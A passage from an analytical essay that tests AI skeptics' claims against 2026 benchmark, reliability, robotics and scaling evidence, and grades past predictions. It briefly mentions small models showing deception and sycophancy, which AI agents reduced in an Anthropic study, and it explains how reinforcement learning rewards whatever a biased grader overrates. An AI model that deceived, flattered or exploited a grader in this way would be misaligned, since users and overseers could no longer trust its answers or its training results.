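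Outside statisticians have also checked the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth was easier than it looked. It also makes recent growth more impressive, because the best models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by March 2025 and have still been doubling their horizons quickly.

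*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

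### Long tasks that need judgement

The growth in time horizons comes mostly from tasks with answers that a program can check. METR added some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results, drawing on MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The higher rating suggests improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the staff's view of the designs unless the bar is lower than being useful.

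METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it tested before release. It found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own internal work, as OpenAI did on November 18 in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The kind of task evidently mattered at least as much as its length, since the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

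Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the OpenAI figures and similar ones by Google that METR's measure badly overstates what AI can do at work. He compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. For matched models, he finds that projections based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, his projection is 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a general index of benchmark scores, whereas METR's similar figure of 27 hours is for 50 per cent success.

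The gap is probably real but smaller than Naam's ratios. He discusses the objection that some office tasks may be impossible, whereas benchmark designers usually make sure that theirs can be done. If 15 per cent of assigned tasks were impossible, a model would need to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. His comparison is therefore most sensitive to this difference between real work and tests. At 50 per cent success, OpenAI's agents seem to manage tasks of about two to four hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

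*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports Naam's general point. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

### Reliability

A model that can do a task may still fail when asked again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

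The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models, without tools. Their main measure estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. This standard is strict, because if a model gets a question right five times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three.

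The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the 16-answer measure. The table also shows what the 16-answer score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
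| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |
| One human rater | 90.8% | not tested | 21% |

Models do much better than they would if their errors were random, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. This weakens LeCun's argument about compounding errors. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. On one question about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models failed, although most of them could answer the three nearly identical versions of it.

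The human score complicates the claim that models are less reliable than people. Raters worked with pen and paper and typically took a minute per question. They scored 90.8 per cent, but only on the original question in each family, and Kelly and colleagues had already dropped any question that fewer than three of four raters solved. Even so, the best models scored higher on a single try. Nobody tested whether a person could give 16 correct answers in a row, and many people would surely make a mistake.

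The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on a random set of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it, and a variant only if at least one of seven had failed it. The exam is useful for finding weaknesses, but its scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

Most of the weaknesses it found are visual. Errors in perceiving an image made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, mainly misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Human raters did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but counting objects was among the raters' most accurate tasks and the models' least accurate. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55 to 97.5 per cent in mathematics and symbols but only from 67 to 70 per cent in vision, evidently because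 more reasoning cannot make up for misreading the image.

A smaller group of errors gives Marcus some support. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model missed a detail that the question had changed, and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. Marcus has described this failure for decades, though it now accounts for a small share of the model's few mistakes.

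Reliability is also improving quickly on this exam. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 per cent on the 16-answer measure, and its successor scored 73.7. A September version of GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92.4 two months later. This is more encouraging than the result Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues reported in February, but they tested agents on longer jobs, where a single misread image can spoil hours of work.

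### Learning on the job

Sutton's complaint that models don't learn from experience while in use is harder to test, because few benchmarks run for longer than a day. ARC-AGI-3 tests this on a small scale. In May, models could win a level without learning the game. By September, GPT-6 Astra was learning rules on early levels and using them on later ones, which refutes the strongest form of the complaint.

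However, written notes seem to be a poor substitute for memory. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and 17.5 per cent when it had to rely on its notes. These games last a few hours at most. An employee builds up years of experience, and no company can preserve years' worth of a model's reasoning in full and feed it back in.

Changing the parameters would be closer to what Sutton has in mind. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a language model to write its own study notes on a passage and update its parameters from them. The model then answered 47 per cent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it forgot earlier ones. The result,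 from a small model, is better evidence that self-directed updating is possible than that it is ready to use.

Robots are a better example of a system changing through practice. In November 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that it had improved a robot model by training it on its own attempts and on corrections from people. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the robot completed more than twice as many attempts per hour. It learned in rounds of retraining, not while it worked. The delay may not matter much to a company that can collect records from thousands of robots, but a system that learns this way can't pick up an office's habits during its first week.

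### Driving and housework

Driverless cars are now an ordinary service in some places. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with the records of human drivers in the same areas and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

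Those results show that cars can drive safely without people, but LeCun's complaint is about how much experience they need to learn to drive. By the time Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, its cars had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads and billions more in simulation. The service still works only in areas that the company has prepared. LeCun's comparison with a teenage learner is a little unfair, because the teenager has spent 16 years learning to see and move before the first lesson, but even counting those years, Waymo's cars had far more experience.

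Waymo's success is also weak evidence about whether scaling *language models* is enough, since its engineers built the system for driving, with laser sensors and detailed maps.

Household robots are more relevant, because developers often start from a language model. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, though it still made mistakes. The company built π0.5 on a model that already connected images with text, and some of its ability to handle unfamiliar objects came from that earlier training. This is weak evidence against LeCun's view that language models are a dead end for robotics.

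Robots were still far from doing housework dependably. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams controlled simulated robots through 50 household tasks, most of them several minutes long. The winners scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks. Garrido's 70 per cent result suggests that robotics has improved since then, but neither that result nor π0.5 amounts to a robot that a family could leave to do the dishes unsupervised.

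### Which claims have held up

Some of the skeptics' claims were too vague for any result to refute. Rossi says that models must "truly understand", but she doesn't name a task that a system could do only if it understood. LeCun's claim that models lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect is similarly vague. GPT-6 Astra worked out cause and effect in unfamiliar games, but LeCun can still say he meant a different kind. Both claims may be true, but testing them would require a specific task and a pass mark.

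People would broadly agree on what success looked like for Marcus's ten tasks, Sutton's fixed parameters and LeCun's household robot, though they might argue about borderline cases.

| Ability | What skeptics said | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving unfamiliar problems | Models succeed only where tasks resemble their training data | 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2; 70–79% on ARC-AGI-3, or 100% with more memory | Refuted for puzzles and games with fixed rules; untested where the goal is open |
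| Original discovery | Models retrieve answers and cannot invent solutions | Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis | Refuted in mathematics |
| Long tasks | Errors compound, so models fail as tasks get longer | Time horizon up from about 1 hour to as much as 27 hours on checkable software tasks | Refuted as a general rule |
| Judgement | Gains stay concentrated where a machine can check the result | No AI-designed test useful to METR; no model met Epoch's employee standard | Stands, though models are improving |
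| Reliability | Models fail unpredictably on easy tasks | 96–98% on a single try and 86% when consistency counts, with most errors in vision | Stands, but the gap is shrinking and people also make mistakes |
| Learning on the job | Models do not learn from experience after training | Quick learning within a game; parameters normally stay fixed in use | Stands for learning over months |
| Physical skill | No robot does a child's chores, and no car learns to drive in hours | Driverless taxis in prepared areas; robots unreliable at housework | Stands |
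| Understanding | Models predict without truly understanding | No agreed test | Too vague to test |

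## What produced the gains, and whether it can continue

Rising scores support the case for scaling only if scaling caused them. In early 2025, several academics said that scaling had largely stopped working. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped organise the AAAI report, said in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Tip the Scales* that "the benefits of scaling in the conventional sense had plateaued" about a year earlier. He told Live Science that gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". Marcus argued in Fortune (2025) that just adding computing power and data no longer brought massive returns, though he granted that test-time compute was something new to try scaling. TechSpot reported that Narayanan thought test-time compute "unlikely to be a silver bullet".

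### What happened after the plateau

Russell was right about 2023 and early 2024, judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2 in March 2023 and the best model of May 2024 at 128.8. That gain of less than three points in 14 months is smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score.

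By December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, the best score was 142.7, so overall progress had resumed before Russell spoke. But he was talking about scaling "in the conventional sense", and o1 came from a new kind of training. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models not trained to reason at length. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on November 9, 2026, ahead of that trend, according to Epoch's newsletter. Epoch had changed the index's statistical method a few days before, so 174 is not strictly comparable with the older scores.

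GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a test of conventional scaling. It scored 137.6, five points below o1. Josh You of Epoch said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Yet it did about as well as pretraining trends predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, derived a trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, landed on or slightly above that trend, so pretraining still worked, though it had become poor value.

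GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 although OpenAI probably trained it with less computing power. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new ways of training models to reason. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for later training. The new methods made later training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training could match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind of later training.

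Epoch expected scaling up reasoning training to be only a temporary way to improve models with relatively little extra computing power. Developers were increasing the computing power used for reasoning training about tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts with a hundredth of the computing power used for pretraining matches it after eight months. Increasing it further then takes about as much computing power as scaling up all of training. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would need more computing power than GPT-4.5.

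Outside estimates suggest that pretraining started growing again in 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Anthropic's Mythos as plausibly one of the first two models large enough to make full use of 10^27 operations in pretraining. Another post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Mythos 5. Anthropic has not published a figure. The largest run in a summary by Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26. If the guesses are right, conventional scaling probably contributed to this year's gains too.

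### How much each source contributed

Models now improve through larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, more test-time compute, better software around the model, and new algorithms or cleaner data. Nobody outside the companies can say precisely how much each contributed, because developers changed several of them at once.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and found that three had sped up. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit those three best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But heavier reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the study can't separate their effects.

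The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on similar tasks. Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

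The highest estimate of scaling's share is based on models from before this shift. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times the computing power multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent. The paper attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the top models' performance to computing power. Technique mattered far more for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

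The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is probably too high. Mertens and colleagues compared GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, which they treated as the best model of the first year, although GPT-4 was already out and scores 12.6 points higher on Epoch's index. They also used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5, eight times the largest run that Epoch lists. On their figures, computing power at the frontier grew 5,000-fold, but it grew only about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The 7.5-fold gain in efficiency that they found across the industry over roughly the same period would have mattered nearly as much as that tenfold growth. Scale was still the largest factor when they dropped the outside estimates, but that also removed many of the largest company models. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much computing power those models use to answer.

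Studies of newer systems credit scaling with a smaller share of the gains. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Parker Whitfill and colleagues attributed 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to computing power. Tadepalli considers anything from 31 to 71 per cent plausible.

Researchers also measure software progress as the factor by which the computing power needed for a given result falls each year. Their estimates vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold a year, lower than some earlier estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate here. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, offers tenfold as a loose guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)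 and *The Price of Progress* (2025) give estimates between the highest and lowest.

| Estimate | What it compares | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training at a fixed model size and amount of data | 1.6-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | The cost of running open models at a fixed score, leaving out cheaper hardware | 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed MMLU-Pro score | About 3.5-fold |
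| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for Meta's LLaMA models at a fixed capability | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Ho | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | The cheapest model to reach each level of capability | 60-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure fully counts a small model that learns from a large one's answers, even though the small model only matches an existing capability. Ho suspects that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data. In February 2026, he also noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that computing power explains nearly all the gains.

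Scaling and new ideas are also difficult to separate in principle. An earlier study, which Ho co-wrote, estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for that gain by training small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold, and all of them together improved it less than tenfold.

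The exception was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network. The transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. That switch and the Chinchilla rule for balancing size and data account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The transformer was a new idea, but most of its value appeared only when developers used more computation. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and extending the results to 2023 means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

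The effect of surrounding software is easiest to see when the model stays the same, as when OpenAI's own set-up raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly full marks. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue on theoretical grounds that AGI will come from systems of specialised agents, not from scaling a single model. They show that dividing a learner's work into simpler tasks can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. But their proof assumes that the system sends each task to the right agent with negligible error, and achieving that may be much of the difficulty.

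### Why both sides cite the same record

| Source of progress | Narrow scaling? | Broad scaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Yes | Yes |
| More reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| More test-time compute | No | Yes |
| Better software around the model | No | Usually |
| New algorithms and better data | No | Only if the changes are small |

A skeptic who meant narrow scaling can say that the warning was right. OpenAI's biggest pretrained model disappointed the company, and progress resumed when researchers changed their method. A company leader who meant broad scaling can say that the new method also relied on computing power, applied to another stage of training, and that models improved faster than before.

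The disagreement depends on how one classifies o1. Researchers first had to work out how to train a model to reason at length, and developers then scaled the method up. Altman had said in November 2023 that AGI would take another breakthrough, and o1 appeared ten months later. If ideas like this count as part of scaling, the broad view fits the past two years well. If they count as breakthroughs, then scaling needed one, and the industry found it quickly.

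### Running out of text

Pretraining needs new text as well as chips. In *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They revised this in June 2024, after research had shown that carefully filtered web pages work well and that models can usefully train on the same text several times. They then estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They predicted that the largest training sets would match that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers kept training small models on unusually large amounts of text.

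Progress need not stop at those dates, which mark when the supply of new public text stops growing with demand. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a leading model in 2028 could have 15 times the pretraining compute of one from 2026 but 4.5 times less text than it should. A more efficient design, which uses only a small part of the network for each token, would double the benefit of the extra compute to 30-fold. The shortage of text might then reduce it to about 20-fold, though these numbers are rough.

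Developers can also have models write training text. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97 per cent of its abilities for about 3 per cent of the computing power. Training on a larger model's output reduces the computing power needed, but doesn't by itself improve the best model. For that, developers need a way to throw out bad answers, such as a program that checks whether solutions are correct.

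Live Science raised the worry that models trained on AI-written text would collapse as their errors built up. This happened in experiments where each generation of models learned mostly from the output of the previous one. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that keeping the original human data in the mix prevented the collapse. Synthetic data is a good substitute for human text in mathematics and programming, but a less certain one where good answers are hard to tell from bad.

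### Tasks that are hard to check

Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. A developer who wants to train a model to write strategy papers can have another model grade them against a list of criteria. Suppose the grader picks the better of two papers 60 per cent of the time. If its mistakes were random, the majority verdict of 101 gradings would be right about 98 per cent of the time, and the developer could get reliable verdicts by paying for more grading. But a model tends to make the same mistake each time it grades the same paper. Training then rewards whatever the grader overrates, and more computing power makes the problem worse.

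Developers can partly avoid this by waiting for real outcomes, such as whether customers renewed a contract. Those outcomes are reliable but slow to arrive, and a model may need thousands of them. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other tasks. METR's ratings of how well models design tests have improved over the past year, which suggests some carry-over, but results on WeirdML suggest that it can be weak even within programming. The companies' case depends heavily on carry-over, and no published study has measured it well.

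### Chips, money and electricity

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six), according to Epoch AI's summary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for the most compute-intensive models. Part of this growth can't continue, because it came from longer training runs. Epoch estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018 and that an end to this trend could slow compute growth after 2027. Without that third, fivefold growth becomes about threefold, unless developers buy more chips to compensate.

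So far, AI companies are buying more computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023. If its spending kept quadrupling each year from an annual rate of about $40 billion, it would reach $640 billion a year by late 2028 and $2.6 trillion by late 2029, about 8 per cent of the American economy. This growth must therefore slow before the end of the decade unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

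Physical limits look less immediate. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, Google DeepMind commissioned a study of scaling up to 2030, in which Epoch examined computing power, electricity and data and found each obstacle "likely to be surmountable". In an earlier study, from August 2024, Epoch identified electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints but judged training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations feasible by 2030. A run of that size would use 400 times as many operations as Grok 4's training run, and would still need someone willing to pay for it.

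*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that also need computing power, so in its model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about nine and a half months. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take 19 months. A slowdown of that size would have little effect on forecasts for 2028 but a large effect on forecasts that need ten more doublings.

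Falling costs ease the pressure on budgets. Epoch's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* had found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, some of it due to competition and cheaper hardware.

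These figures show how quickly an existing ability becomes cheap, which affects how widely people use it. They are a weaker guide to what the next ability will cost. Developers tend to spend the savings on longer reasoning and larger runs, so the best available result can become more expensive even as older results get cheaper.

### Can AI invent what it lacks?

Company leaders say that even if scaling falls short, AI researchers will find whatever is missing. Two studies from August 2026 provide conflicting evidence on this.

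Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents at Anthropic ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November and reported that two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

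The results are compatible because the agents in the first study could test their ideas. A researcher who can run a thousand cheap experiments doesn't need to know in advance which will work. Suppose one idea in 100 is good. If a test costs $1,000, finding a good idea costs about $100,000, and a lab can afford to choose ideas poorly. If each test requires a $10 million training run, finding a good idea costs about $1 billion, and a person who can pick out the promising ones is worth a lot.

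Whether AI can find a missing ingredient therefore depends partly on whether small experiments can reveal it. Some of the abilities skeptics want are easy to measure at small scale, such as learning a new task from few examples. But small experiments can also understate an improvement. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs was four times as large at 3 × 10^16 operations as at 10^15, so a small test would have badly understated it. Testing whether a system can learn a job over several months is also slow, however many agents work on it.

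Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, approaches the question mathematically. He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, or people become the bottleneck. It also has to do more work per unit of computing power, or the fixed supply of chips limits how much research AI can do. For each requirement he calculates a return, the number of doublings that follow from one doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. The return on efficiency is:

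r = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

Both growth rates are annual and continuously compounded. The second return, on taking over tasks, is 3.45. Both returns are very uncertain, with ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for the first and 0.60 to 8.22 for the second. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability that progress will accelerate.

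The model is probably biased somewhat towards acceleration. It includes the chips needed to run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments and training. If the best ideas show their advantage only at large scale, as the transformer did, a shortage of chips for that work could limit progress. The model also assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none above it. TASTE is a counterexample, since choosing between two written proposals is a short task that models still do badly. Ho thinks automated researchers might find ways around the shortage of chips, but considers the evidence on either side weak.

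AI is already speeding up the routine part of the work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. This figure measures how much code they produced, not whether they had better ideas about what to build.

### Findings that would separate the two views

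More high scores in mathematics and programming would not settle much, because both sides now expect them. Other results would be more informative:

- **Scaling with the method fixed.** A company could train the same model with ten times as much reinforcement learning and publish its results on abilities it had not trained for. If judgement and learning on the job improved along with coding, broad scaling would look sufficient. If only the practised skills improved, Marcus would have the better explanation.
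- **An idea from AI.** An AI system might propose a training method that lets models keep learning in use, and pick it out from the alternatives without help. The skeptics would then have been right about what was missing, and the company leaders right that AI could supply it.
- **Long projects.** Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either result would say more about dates than about methods, since a new technique could have produced it.
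- **A slowdown in spending.** If growth in computing power falls by half later this decade and progress slows in proportion, computing power was probably driving it. If progress continues at the same rate, researchers' ideas mattered more than the scaling laws suggest.

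## How earlier predictions from both sides have fared

Company leaders and skeptics have both made predictions specific enough to check. The table lists ten of them. Some of the verdicts are debatable.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text will ever learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Wrong |
| Marcus, May 2022 | Tesla will not ship fully self-driving cars "this year or next" | Right |
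| Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, an hour's chat with AI could be like talking to "a generally well educated human" | Mostly right |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce | Mostly wrong |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No single system will do more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025 | Right |
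| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
| Musk, June 2025 | Superintelligence in 2025 or "next year for sure" | Almost certainly wrong |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | Right |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI will make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | Too cautious |

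### Company leaders

Musk tends to predict that AI smarter than any person is about two years away, as he did in both April 2024 and January 2026. He based the 2024 date largely on hardware, which he said was growing at least tenfold a year, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. But he didn't say how many chips such a system needs, and growth in chips can't give a date without that number. The yearly scorecard *2025 in AI predictions* calls his forecast for 2025 "mostly false" and adds that grading is difficult because AI's abilities are so uneven.

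Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he added that AI might write essentially all code within a year. His deadline for AI to write 90 per cent of code passed in September 2025. In April of that year, Google had said that AI was producing more than 30 per cent of the company's new code. In October, Amodei said that his forecast had already come true at Anthropic and some of its customers, though not for every team. He had originally said "the code" without limiting it to Anthropic's, so on an ordinary reading he was wrong, although AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. *2025 in AI predictions* also objects that the number of lines is not a relevant measure.

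His 2026 date for powerful AI is harder to judge, because he said only that it could come that early. If he meant a 10 per cent chance, his estimate could be accurate even if powerful AI doesn't arrive this year. With less than four weeks left in the year, no public system fits his description, given METR's doubts that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's statement that it *expected* such systems by early 2027 is a clearer forecast, which can be checked within months.

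Altman's prediction about science fared better than his predictions about work. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website that uses AI models to check its verdicts, marks his forecast about agents in 2025 as missed. That verdict is slightly harsh, since programmers did begin handing whole jobs to agents that year, but there was little sign of the change in companies' output that he had also suggested. His prediction of "novel insights" in 2026 came true in mathematics, although five months after he made it, his own company was forecasting only very small discoveries for that year.

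### Marcus's wall and his wagers

Marcus's March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which people often cite as the skeptics' great mistake, is hard to grade because its argument included no date or threshold. In its central paragraphs, reprinted in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), Marcus claimed that getting better at predicting words is not the same as deep comprehension. He also claimed that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might not hold forever.

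The title of Gary Marcus's March 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was plainly wrong as a forecast for the next year or two. ChatGPT came out less than nine months later, and GPT-4 a year later. The article's warning about scaling has proved more accurate. By early 2025, larger pretraining runs improved models too little to justify their cost, even though scaling laws still roughly held. Altman had responded to the article by asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". LeCun, who has always defended deep learning and objects only to relying on language models, also mocked it.

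Some proponents of scaling were overconfident too. Two months after Marcus's article, Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote, "It’s all about scale now! The Game is Over!" If he meant larger models and more data, the industry's later turn to reasoning models is evidence against his claim.

Marcus has also offered bets, and their terms leave less room for argument. In 2022 Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000 on it. Musk would win if AI could do three of these five things in 2029:

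- follow a film and explain the characters' motives
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus later clarified that a single system had to do all three tasks. Other people raised the stake to $500,000, and Marcus (2022) accused Musk in Fortune of misleading the public, but Musk did not take the bet. Marcus had listed the tasks from easiest to hardest for most people. The order looks very different for AI, which has come closest to doing the last task and is still far from doing the cooking task.

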